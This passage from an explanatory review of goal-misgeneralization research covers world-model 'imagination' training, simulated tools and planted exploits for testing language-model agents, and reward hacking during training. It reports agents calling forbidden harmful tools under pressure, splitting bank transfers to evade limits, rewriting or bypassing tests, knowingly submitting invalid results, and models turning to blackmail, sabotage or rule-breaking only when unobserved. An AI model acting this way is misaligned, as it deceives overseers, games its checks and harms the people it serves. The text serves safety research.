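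To choose a move, MuZero applies $g$ repeatedly to different sequences of actions without playing them in the real game. It concentrates this search on actions that $f$ favours or that have led to high predicted rewards. In Go, chess and shogi, it ran 800 such simulations per move. Training adjusts $f$ towards the actions the search favoured, so the policy learns from simulated results. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules.

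Some agents improve their policy entirely inside a learned world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recordings of the video game *Minecraft*. It learned a world model, a first policy and a reward model from the recordings, then practised inside the world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game itself.

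### Imagination mode

The group's imagination mode would add powers with random effects to this kind of practice. While the mode lasts, the agent acts only inside its world model and has $k$ extra actions. Each is a number $c_i$, chosen by the agent, that pushes the internal state along a fixed random direction $v_i$. One imagined step could be written as

$$z_{t+1}=g(z_t,a_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_{t,i}\,v_i$$

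where $g$ now stands only for the predicted next state. The agent imagines many short runs of $n$ steps, and a utility function $U$ scores the internal states in each run. The scores give a better estimate of which actions are worth taking, and training moves the policy towards those actions.

Suppose a push happens to move the imagined coin to the left of an agent that has learned to go right. The agent scores nothing in runs where it keeps going right and scores well in runs where it turns back, so training makes turning back more likely in similar states.

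For the stronger version, in which the agent creates its preferred world, Gillen described a MuZero with an extra action that overwrites some or all of the internal state. An agent whose proxy goal is to reach the right-hand wall might write a world in which it stands at the wall without having collected the coin. That world would score worse than one in which the agent had collected the coin, and training could correct the agent.

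However, comparing the agent's world with a single example of success would penalise differences that don't matter. If the example shows a yellow coin collected in the top corner, an agent that imagines collecting a red coin elsewhere would score lower. The designers would need a function that identifies success in any form, which again means a utility function over internal states.

### The expected gap to reality

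The group expected lessons from imagination to carry over better than lessons from an external simulator. A policy trained in a simulator must adjust from being powerful there to being powerful in reality, where everything may look different. A policy trained in imagination receives internal states from the same world model before and after its real abilities grow. In the comments on *Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, Gillen argued that the shift when those abilities grow would be "strictly smaller" than without the method. A weak agent can't reach most states, but imagination would let it practise in them. The remaining shift would depend mainly on how much the world model's representations had changed in the meantime.

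That argument is plausible for the form of the policy's inputs, but it also requires the imagined states to resemble those the model would produce if the agent really had the power. If the agent later moves a real coin, it will see the result, and $h$ will encode what it sees. A random push may land far from that encoding.

### Which numbers move the coin?

One commenter asked how anyone could identify the part of MuZero's world model that corresponds to "move the coin". Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the internal state as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it". They trained it only to help predict rewards, values and policies, so it need not contain a recognisable coin.

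Random pushes avoid the question, because nobody has to know what a direction means before the agent tries it. The difficulty is that a random direction changes many things at once. Suppose the internal state has $d=1{,}000$ numbers, and moving the coin by one square corresponds to a single direction among them. With $k=10$ random pushes, the cleanest combination that moves the coin by a full square also changes the rest of the state by roughly

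$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}-1}\approx 10$$

times as much. With a state of only 32 numbers, the figure would be about 1.5, so the method looks more practical for compact models. Designers could also encode two boards that differ only in the position of the coin and use the difference between the two internal states as a push. But that works only for features they already know to matter.

Developers would also want to see what the agent had imagined. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a decoder network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures. The decoder had little overall effect on how well the agents played. The pictures of Go positions were clear, but in the Atari game Breakout the ball was missing even before the agent had imagined any steps. The agent still played Breakout well, so its internal state probably held some information about the ball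 that the decoder failed to show. A coin in a busy scene could disappear in the same way, and a person checking the pictures would not know whether the agent had moved it. Dreamer 4 is a better starting point in this respect, because Hafner and colleagues trained its internal representation to reconstruct video frames from the start.

### States the model has never seen

A push can also produce a state that the model can't represent sensibly, such as a coin spread across two cells or a list of numbers that matches no possible board. The function $g$ would still return a prediction, and the policy would learn from it.

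Learned models become unreliable well before that point. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predictions with the true results in three simple environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and Breakout. Errors in the predicted rewards were larger for sequences of actions the agent was less likely to take. The paper also tested planning without the learned policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. Planning still worked to some extent for the pole, though much worse than with a perfect model, and failed completely in the other two environments. MuZero seems to plan well partly because its policy keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate, and imagination mode would take the search away from those actions.

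More recent world models have a related weakness. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, trained models on one task and tested them on others where every state and action was familiar but the combinations were rare. In one training task, an agent pushes a block to a target, so when the agent is far from the block, it moves towards it. A model trained on this data became less sensitive to the action it was given, as though it were predicting the agent's usual behaviour. It then did badly on a task in which the agent had to avoid the block. Several kinds of world model failed, including some that received exact positions instead of images, so trouble interpreting images can't be the whole explanation.

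This kind of failure could make training in imagination mode strengthen the proxy goal it is meant to expose. If a world model is trained on runs where the agent always goes right and finds the coin there, it might predict that the agent touches the coin at the right-hand end even after a push has moved the coin. The agent would then receive reward for going right in the imagined runs.

Hafner and colleagues limited such errors by starting Dreamer 4's imagined runs from recorded situations and penalizing the policy for drifting far from a frozen copy that had learned from the recordings. Designers of imagination mode could similarly use small pushes, keep runs short, and discard runs that the world model considers very unlikely. Guei and colleagues' results support short runs, since errors generally grew with each imagined step, and in the Atari games predictions became much worse beyond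 the five steps used in training. But discarding too many strange runs would remove much of what the agent was supposed to learn from.

The group's planned gridworld experiment would not have tested any of this, because every variable in its hand-written model had a known meaning and every prediction was correct.

### Where the utility function would come from

The group acknowledged that imagination mode needs an "aligned" utility function, one that correctly scores any sequence of internal states. If that function were wrong, the extra powers would make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about an agent that plans with a learned world model and a biased reward model. Improving the world model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

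Even if designers had a correct $U$, they might still need to correct the learned policy, which is what imagination mode was meant to do. A planner could score imagined futures directly with $U$, but it can't examine every action, so it relies on the policy to suggest which ones to examine. A policy that has learned a proxy may never suggest the actions that $U$ would favour.

The group hoped to obtain $U$ through its plan for finding human values in a world model. Designers would first train the model only to predict observations. A program called the "agentometer" would then search the model for agents. The agentometer and a second program, which recognised one particular person (the operator), would together estimate the operator's policy. Finally, a "utiliscope" would estimate which utility functions best explain that policy.

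The calculation starts with a measure of how skilfully a policy $\pi$ pursues a utility function $U$. Writing $U(\pi)$ for the expected utility that $\pi$ achieves and $\pi'$ for a random policy, the measure is

$$s(\pi,U)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,U(\pi')\ge U(\pi)\,\big]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the operator, the score is 10. The utiliscope would then weigh each candidate by this skill and by its simplicity:

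$$P(U\mid\pi)\ \propto\ 2^{-K(U)}\cdot 2^{\,s(\pi,U)}$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. Each extra bit halves a candidate's weight, and each extra point of skill doubles it. We need the skill term because the same behaviour can be a skilful pursuit of one goal or a clumsy pursuit of another, and simplicity alone can't determine which.

The group built a working toy version with very few possible policies and utility functions. Applying it to a neural network is far harder, because the agentometer has to find the computation that represents the operator and replace it with random alternatives. The group said it was unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in such a model.

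The group had become less confident in the plan by the time they published it. Gillen had first thought that a policy with the wrong goal was a side issue for agents of this kind, but came to see it as the main problem. Another member no longer expected systems like EfficientZero to lead to human-level AI. A third had found that choosing the right starting assumptions about utility functions was a bigger problem than expected.

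### Asking people about imagined behaviour

Designers can instead ask people to judge imagined behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which does this before the agent acts on its learned reward. Of the methods that have been tested, it is the most similar to imagination mode.

ReQueST first learns to predict its environment from recorded behaviour. It then invents short sequences of events, called queries, and asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and together they form a reward model. The method makes four kinds of query:

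- behaviour on which the networks disagree most, where a label is likely to change the reward model
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal a flaw that an agent would exploit
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger
- behaviour as different as possible from anything labelled so far

For each kind, a function $J(\tau)$ measures how well a sequence $\tau$ fits the description. The method searches for the sequence that maximizes

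$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the world model gives to the sequence. A high $\lambda$ keeps queries realistic, and a low one lets them become strange.

Reddy and colleagues used programs in place of human users and tested three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, moving to a goal on a flat map, and driving a simulated racing car. On the map, the agent trained in the corner opposite a trap, then started beside the trap and had to get around it. The reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose queries covered only behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. Early in training, the queries with the highest predicted reward lay beyond the goal, because the reward model wrongly treated going further in the same direction as always good. The simulated user's labels corrected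 this error before any agent could exploit it.

The map task was designed to favour ReQueST. Queries could place the agent anywhere, including places it could not have reached in one step, much like teleporting. In the racing game, where unrealistic queries were hard to understand, ReQueST worked best when every query followed the model's predictions. So an unrealistic situation was useful only if the user could still judge it. When the map and digit tests used the same conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than learning from real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

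*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the approach with real people. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, and another 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing. After a first round of random clips, the team used only those with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

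Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were due to contractors' mistakes. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent learned to eat all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. Contractors gave higher marks the closer the agent was to an apple, which would have made standing beside one forever the best policy, so the team had to add a bonus for eating it.

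In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing them apart, without eating anything. The ordinary agent did this, while the ReQueST agent mostly left the blocks alone and ate apples. The ReQueST agent had learned about the blocks from people who could see that touching them was wrong. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people don't recognise.

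ReQueST corrects a learned reward, whereas imagination mode assumes a correct one and tries to fix the policy. ReQueST also gives the agent no new actions to practise. In the map, racing and apple tasks, its agents chose actions by searching for the imagined future with the highest predicted reward, so they had no learned policy that could hold a proxy goal. The results support asking people about imagined behaviour, but they do not show whether practice with imagined powers would change what a policy pursues.

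The two methods could be combined. The agent would use its extra actions in imagination, people would label the strangest results, and the corrected reward model would serve as $U$ when training the policy. But people can label only what they see, so a decoder that leaves out the coin would make their labels wrong as well.

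## Simulated tools and permissions for language-model agents

Adding a capability is much easier with a language model. A language-model agent acts by writing requests, called tool calls, and an ordinary program carries them out, for example by searching a folder or sending an email. The program returns the result to the model as text. To add a capability, developers only have to describe a new tool and decide what text it returns. The model can use the tool immediately, whereas a gridworld agent needs practice before it can teleport.

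An added capability for a language-model agent may be a simulated tool, a permission, a credential such as a password, or access to the agent's own scoring, such as its test files.

Suppose developers want to know how an office assistant would use power over other people's calendars. A test could run like this:

1. The developers describe a tool that cancels any colleague's booking, and add a rule against using it without the colleague's consent.
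2. They ask the assistant to find a meeting room at a time when every room is taken.
3. The assistant chooses a tool. If it chooses the cancelling tool, a program replies that a room is now free, although no real booking has changed.
4. The program records the choice and the steps that led to it, and the assistant continues from the reply.

### A tool is not a skill

A simulated tool gives a model the apparent results of a skill it may lack. For instance, a tool described as breaking into a server can report success even if the model could not break into anything. Developers learn whether the model would use the tool to break in when offered it, but not whether a model with real hacking skills would think of breaking in, or how it would do so.

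Listing a simulated tool can bias a test in either direction. The list might give the model an idea it would never have had, which could make it look more dangerous than it is. But the tool's name and any warning attached to it could make the model look safer than it is, because an option that a skilled model works out for itself has neither. Simulated tools are therefore better evidence of what the present model would do with a new permission than of what a more capable successor would do.

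### Two tools for one task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) used simulated tools to test what models would do with dangerous capabilities. Its 5,874 tasks cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. The tasks pair each of 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure.

In each scenario, the agent has a workplace task, some tools for looking up information, and two tools that can supposedly complete the task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions say that both achieve the same end. They also name the harmful tool, warn the agent not to use it and describe the damage it would do.

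The agent first has up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, with up to 12 more turns after each. The messages may bring a deadline closer, threaten to replace the agent, or suggest that nobody will check its actions. Later messages come from more senior people. The agent fails the scenario if it calls the harmful tool even once. The table gives the failure rates for six of the 12 models and the average for all 12.

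| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Same pressure, harmful tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

For the last column, the researchers gave the harmful tool a name that sounded routine. The tool did the same thing and the agent received the same warnings, but o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public leaderboard, had almost no correlation with its failure rate. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

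Pressure may not explain the whole increase between the first two columns, because a run with pressure can last 13 times as long and a single harmful call at any point counts as a failure. Running the test for the same number of turns with neutral messages would show how much the extra length matters. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message, which is some evidence that the messages themselves had an effect.

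### A safe tool that never works

The safe tool always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so correcting its own request won't help. Sehwag and colleagues designed the error this way to make the agent choose deliberately between persisting with the safe tool and switching to the harmful one. Only the harmful tool ever completes the task, although they call the two functionally equivalent. The harmful tool is also easier to call because it needs no inputs, while the agent may have to look up several for the safe one. The agent can decline to continue, but it still receives the next pressure message.

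This design does make the test better at exposing one proxy. Suppose the true goal is to complete the task without breaking the rules, and the proxy goal is to complete it. If the safe tool worked, an agent with the proxy goal might happen to choose it. When the safe tool fails, every way of completing the task breaks the rules, so the scenario meets the stricter condition discussed earlier, that every policy that is best for the proxy is very bad for the true goal.

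However, the failure rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary use, where the safe tool would usually work. Agents that eventually chose the harmful tool had first tried the safe one about three times on average, and some might never have switched if it had worked. Developers could check this by making the safe tool work in some episodes. A tool that fails every time might also lead a model to infer that it is being tested.

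### Goal, obedience or inattention

A model may make a harmful tool call even if it has no proxy goal. It may give someone's repeated demands for a result more weight than the original rules, or give the warning too little attention.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that the harmful tool was not allowed. So the models could apply the rule when asked about it, but they may not have taken it into account while working on the task.

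Renaming the tool changed o4-mini's behavior, which suggests that inattention was part of the problem. The name should matter little to a model that pursues the task regardless of the harm, and a model that took the described damage into account should have avoided the tool under either name. The name hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its failure rate rose from 3.7% to 77.8% over the longer runs with pressure. That pattern fits obedience better than inattention, although it also fits a proxy goal that becomes visible only after the safe tool has failed.

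The models most often argued that the harmful call was necessary to complete the task. In other cases they blamed the pressure, claimed that the benefits outweighed the risks or, less often, appealed to the good of the organization. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted these explanations into categories. The explanations don't establish why the models made the call, because a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

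Developers could change the test to separate these causes. If the agent is merely obeying, it should behave very differently when the same manager tells it that it may leave the task unfinished. If it is inattentive, repeating the warning just before each choice should help. If neither change makes much difference, a proxy goal becomes a more likely explanation.

### The same model with and without tools

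In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested the same models with and without tools. They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger payments to get around it. In the text-only condition, the model received the request and the rules but could only write a reply. In the other two conditions, it could make transfers and write to files. The bank blocked forbidden transfers in one of these conditions and let them go through in the other.

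The team tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in 1,500 runs. They used baseline requests and four other kinds that put more strain on the rules. The text-only columns show how often a model gave advice that broke the rules, and the other columns show how often it attempted or made a forbidden transfer.

| Request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
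| Baseline | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama's behaviour changed sharply when it had tools. In the paper's example, a model refuses to transfer $2,000 because of the limit when it has no tools, but makes two transfers of $1,000 when it has them. Mistral's results are more mixed, and tools made no difference to its rate on baseline requests or emergencies. The paper's claim that both models complied perfectly without tools doesn't match its results. The comparison is also imperfect because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the text-only condition can measure only bad advice.

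Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking forbidden actions can hide how often an agent attempts them. For requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases at the bank that blocked them, and completed them in 41% at the bank that didn't. Blocking can't explain the lower figure, because it comes from the bank that blocked nothing. The paper gives the sample size as 50 in one place and 100 in another. Since 41 violations would be 82% of 50 and 41% of 100, the gap could be a counting error. Recording blocked attempts is still good practice, because an agent that keeps trying to break a rule may succeed when the block fails.

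The study tests two older models in one simple domain, using requests meant to provoke failures. It still supports testing a model with the permissions it might one day have, since Llama's refusals in conversation did not predict what it would do with a transfer tool.

### Exploits planted for detection

It is easier to test whether an agent abuses a new permission if a program can recognize the abuse. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes a general way to build such tests. The designers start with a task whose ordinary actions form the set $\mathcal{A}_E$, and add a set of new actions, $\mathcal{A}_W$:

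$$\mathcal{A}_{HV}=\mathcal{A}_E\cup\mathcal{A}_W$$

The reward stays the same. Each planted exploit has a corresponding function $h(o,a)$ that equals 1 if taking action $a$ after observation $o$ triggers the exploit, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's text games, the new actions let the agent search and edit files. Some files contain the solution to a puzzle, and others reveal a bug in the game's code.

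Giving an agent extra simulated tools or permissions is close to an expanded episode, because the task and reward stay the same but the agent can take more actions. Across 12 models and four types of exploit, the average hack rate was 17.2%, but a model's behaviour with one exploit poorly predicted its behaviour with another. For example, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. Developers who test only one permission could easily miss a problem that testing another would reveal.

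The function $h$ detects what an agent does, but the agent's reason can still be unclear. The standard instructions don't forbid looking at other files, and any agent that opens the hidden solution counts as hacking, even if it was only exploring. Two results make accidents a less likely explanation. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common, but some agents still cheated. And in a series of word games, a model that had cheated once almost always did so again.

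*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents had cheated in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid.

### Training with access to the grader

The models in these tests did not learn from the results of their choices. Training can change how a model uses a permission, especially if the permission gives it control over its own reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early study of this by Carson Denison and colleagues, used a sequence of tasks that a model could game, ending with one that gave it access to its own reward. Later researchers also deliberately gave models such access to see what they would do.

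In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite the function that tested their solutions to programming problems, but never told them to do so. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing all the tests.

Both models often tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step, but usually failed because their new tests still checked the solution, which was wrong. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, but seldom succeeded. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with code that printed a message and checked nothing. The same sequence occurred in all five repeated runs of each model. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi kept solving them without cheating, but Llama still turned to cheating.

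After training some models with write access and others without it, Wu and Tang gave both groups access on new problems. Phi models trained with access cheated 99.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those trained without it. For Llama, the rates were 78.9% and 1.9%. A model could therefore look safe in a short test of a new permission, even though further training with that permission would teach it to cheat most of the time.

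The reward for these models was faulty, because passing altered tests earned as much reward as solving the problem. The 2022 proposal assumes a correct reward, under which altering the tests would earn nothing. *Countdown-Code* comes closer to that condition. Its task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. A separate program can still check exactly whether the model solved the original problem, so researchers know when it has passed the test without doing so.

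The ordinary reward paid for any passed test. For one model that had learned to cheat, the researchers tried reducing the reward by $p$ when the model cheated:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{passes the test and solves the problem}\\ 1-p & \text{passes the test only}\\ 0 & \text{fails the test}\end{cases}$$

The experiment tested penalties of $p=0.25$, $0.5$ and $0.75$. Each reduced cheating to below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. The proposal requires that cheating earn nothing, which would take $p=1$, but the experiment did not test that value.

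Telling the model not to edit the tests also suppressed cheating, but the stricter instruction reduced its success on the real problems to zero. As with the corridor agent that avoided its extra action, less misuse did not mean that the model had learned the intended task.

The researchers had unintentionally taught the model to cheat. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on solutions written by o4-mini, and about 1.2% of those solutions cheated. When they removed these and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any method they tried. When developers can identify the source of a bad habit this clearly, removing that source may work better than correcting the habit later.

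### Planted flaws and existing ones

Planted exploits are easy to measure, but they may differ from the flaws a model would find by itself. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) planted simple exploits, such as hiding the answer in a maths question or accepting any negative number as correct, and trained the model on hard problems to encourage it to find them.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared planted loopholes with those in realistic systems of regulation. Models soon found most of the planted loopholes, whereas in the realistic systems they kept adapting after earlier exploits were closed. The best model trained only on the realistic systems found more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the planted sets, by more than 15 percentage points. Designers who plant a few exploits may therefore learn whether a model can find those flaws, but little about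 how it would keep searching.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied flaws already present in language models used as judges. Some judges, for example, accept an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers measured how often a judge wrongly accepted each such pattern and how often the model being trained already produced it. They then ran training four times with one pattern blocked, and correctly predicted which pattern would take over in three of the four runs. The judge's error rates alone predicted none of them. As in the corridor example, it mattered how often the model tried something. Developers choosing which permissions to simulate could therefore first measure how often the model already tries to use each one.

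## Whether the lesson holds when the added capabilities are gone

Developers train an agent in expanded episodes so that it will behave better in ordinary ones, but an agent can do everything right in both kinds of training episode and still not have learned this.

An invented example shows how, using the five-cell corridor again, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the coin. In expanded episodes ($k=1$), it has an added capability and the coin may be at either end. In ordinary training episodes ($k=0$), it has no added capability and the coin is always at the right end. The agent could learn this policy:

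$$\pi(k)=\begin{cases}\text{walk to the coin} & \text{if } k=1\\ \text{walk right} & \text{if } k=0\end{cases}$$

It earns 1 in every training episode, so its training regret is zero. An agent that always seeks the coin also has zero regret, so the reward doesn't favour either agent. In deployment, $k$ is always 0. If the coin is on the left half the time, the first agent averages 0.5 and the second averages 1.

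Selecting levels by regret doesn't rule this policy out. The guarantee in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers only changes "within the specified level space", and an ordinary episode with the coin on the left was not in that space. Adding such episodes would fix the proxy, but then designers wouldn't need the added capability.

Designers could instead withdraw the capability partway through an episode. Suppose the agent moves the coin to the left, loses the power to move it, and has to finish with ordinary steps. For a policy that sees only the current board, the rest of the episode is the same as an ordinary episode with the coin on the left, so the agent would miss the reward by walking right. An agent with memory might still learn to treat episodes in which it had the power as a special case. Imagination mode, as described in 2022, wouldn't have this effect because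 it changes only imagined states and leaves the real coin where it was.

### Which rule is simpler

In the comments on *Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, the 2022 group conceded that an agent might seek good outcomes when it had its powers and "act unaligned otherwise". They hoped it would act well in both cases, because a single goal should be a simpler function for the network to represent, and they thought it reasonable to assume that training favours simple functions. The commenter who had raised the issue worried that a rule about the power itself, such as always or never using it, might often be simpler still.

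For the corridor policy, counting the parts supports the group. The conditional policy has to include coin-seeking, walking right and a check on which to use, while the general policy needs only coin-seeking. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this kind of comparison precise for networks that learn from labelled examples. In their theory, a network picks the predictor $p$ with the lowest total cost

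$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its errors cost. If two rules fit the training data perfectly, $D$ is zero for both, and the shorter rule wins however much data there is.

The result can change if the conditional rule fits even slightly better. Suppose the agent occasionally misreads the board, so that walking right is a little more reliable than looking for the coin in ordinary training episodes. If the check takes 20 extra bits and saves 0.001 bits per episode, the savings offset the extra bits after 20,000 episodes, and further training favours the conditional rule. Marty and colleagues describe more generally how a learner with enough data may abandon a robust rule for a more complex one that first identifies which environment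 it is in.

A test of the theory used coloured images of handwritten digits. Networks had to judge whether each digit was above or below 5. The colour and a small embedded pattern offered extra clues, but their meaning depended on which environment the image came from. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from one kind of clue to another in the order the theory predicted. Using the embedded patterns required memorizing many of them, which delayed the switch. An agent in an expanded episode may need to read only one number to know that its power is available, so it would have less protection against such a switch. The agent also generates its own training data as it learns, which the theory doesn't cover.

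How long a rule takes to describe also depends on what the learner already knows. An agent that has spent millions of steps learning to walk right already has half of the conditional policy. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about language-model agents that might follow a rule everywhere or only where someone would notice a violation. Simplicity favours following it everywhere, because the agent never has to check whether someone would notice. But training also tends to reuse existing abilities, and a pretrained model can already tell to some extent when someone is likely to notice. It can certainly read its own list of tools. The group's argument should therefore hold best for an agent that trains from scratch and meets both kinds of episode from the beginning.

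An experiment could help settle this, although simplicity is hard to measure in reinforcement learning. The training data keep changing as the agent learns, which makes it difficult to compare network designs after training. *SimBa* (2024), a study of these designs, therefore scores each one by how simple its functions are before training. Earlier studies found that the complexity of a network's functions before training correlates strongly with the complexity of what it later learns. Researchers could train designs with different scores on the same mix of episodes, then remove the power, displace the coin and count how many agents of each design still walk to the right. They would need many runs per design, since changing only the random seed changed the agents' preferences in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

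### When good behaviour stays in its context

Language models can learn to behave well in one context and badly in another. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested several ways of preventing this. The models then looked safe on the usual questions, but some of the bad behaviour returned when a question resembled the bad training data.

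| Training | Cue in the question | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Answer to be formatted as code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Answer to be formatted as code | Near 0% | 0.41% |
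| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | A teaching purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The second row is the most worrying for expanded episodes, because the model saw good and bad examples in the same training run and kept them apart. The third row is more encouraging, because later training on good chats removed nearly all the bad behaviour, even in the context where the model had learned it.

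In an expanded episode, the added capability could act as a cue in the same way, so that the agent behaves well only when it has that capability. The comparison is loose, since Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on deliberately harmful examples, whereas the corridor agent learns from harmless examples to walk right. Their results still show that good behavior in one context is weak evidence of good behavior in another, even when the contexts differ only in the format of the answer.

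### Rewarded, penalized or only recorded

What an agent learns from an exploit in an expanded episode depends on how the developers respond. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks where cheating was rewarded. The models learned to cheat, and they also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. Safety training on chat prompts then made them behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks.

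The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheats, but it is less likely to become misaligned in other ways.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. The model could cheat by exiting the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly all the time.

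Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models rewarded for cheating scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Models given an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Patching the exploits before training also kept misalignment low.

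The researchers also tried to prepare a model by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged in a debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than any of the models without this preparation. A model that says the right things about a simulated power may therefore still draw the wrong lesson from training with it.

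An inoculation prompt can itself become a cue for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, about 12% of answers were misaligned when the model had been trained on its own responses, and about 22% when it had been trained on another model's. A note in an expanded episode saying that a dangerous tool is fine to use in simulation could have a similar effect if the same words appeared in deployment.

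Penalizing the exploit is closer to what the 2022 group wanted, but the penalty has to cover every form the exploit takes. In *Countdown-Code*, one model cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, but a penalty for that would have missed another model, which changed the target number to match a sum it could do.

Penalties also depend on someone noticing the violation. Baum and colleagues imagine an email agent that must never disclose private messages, but could close a stalled deal by forwarding one. If reviewers miss the violation, the agent that forwards the message gets more reward than the agent that follows the rule. Training then favours agents that break the rule only when they expect to get away with it. This could easily happen with expanded episodes, because they are rare and look dangerous, so developers might check them carefully and score ordinary episodes automatically.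 The agent could then treat the added capability as a sign that someone was checking. Developers can weaken that signal by checking a random sample of ordinary episodes just as carefully.

If developers only record the exploit, they teach the agent nothing, good or bad. They can still learn from the record what the agent would do, and decide how to correct it later.

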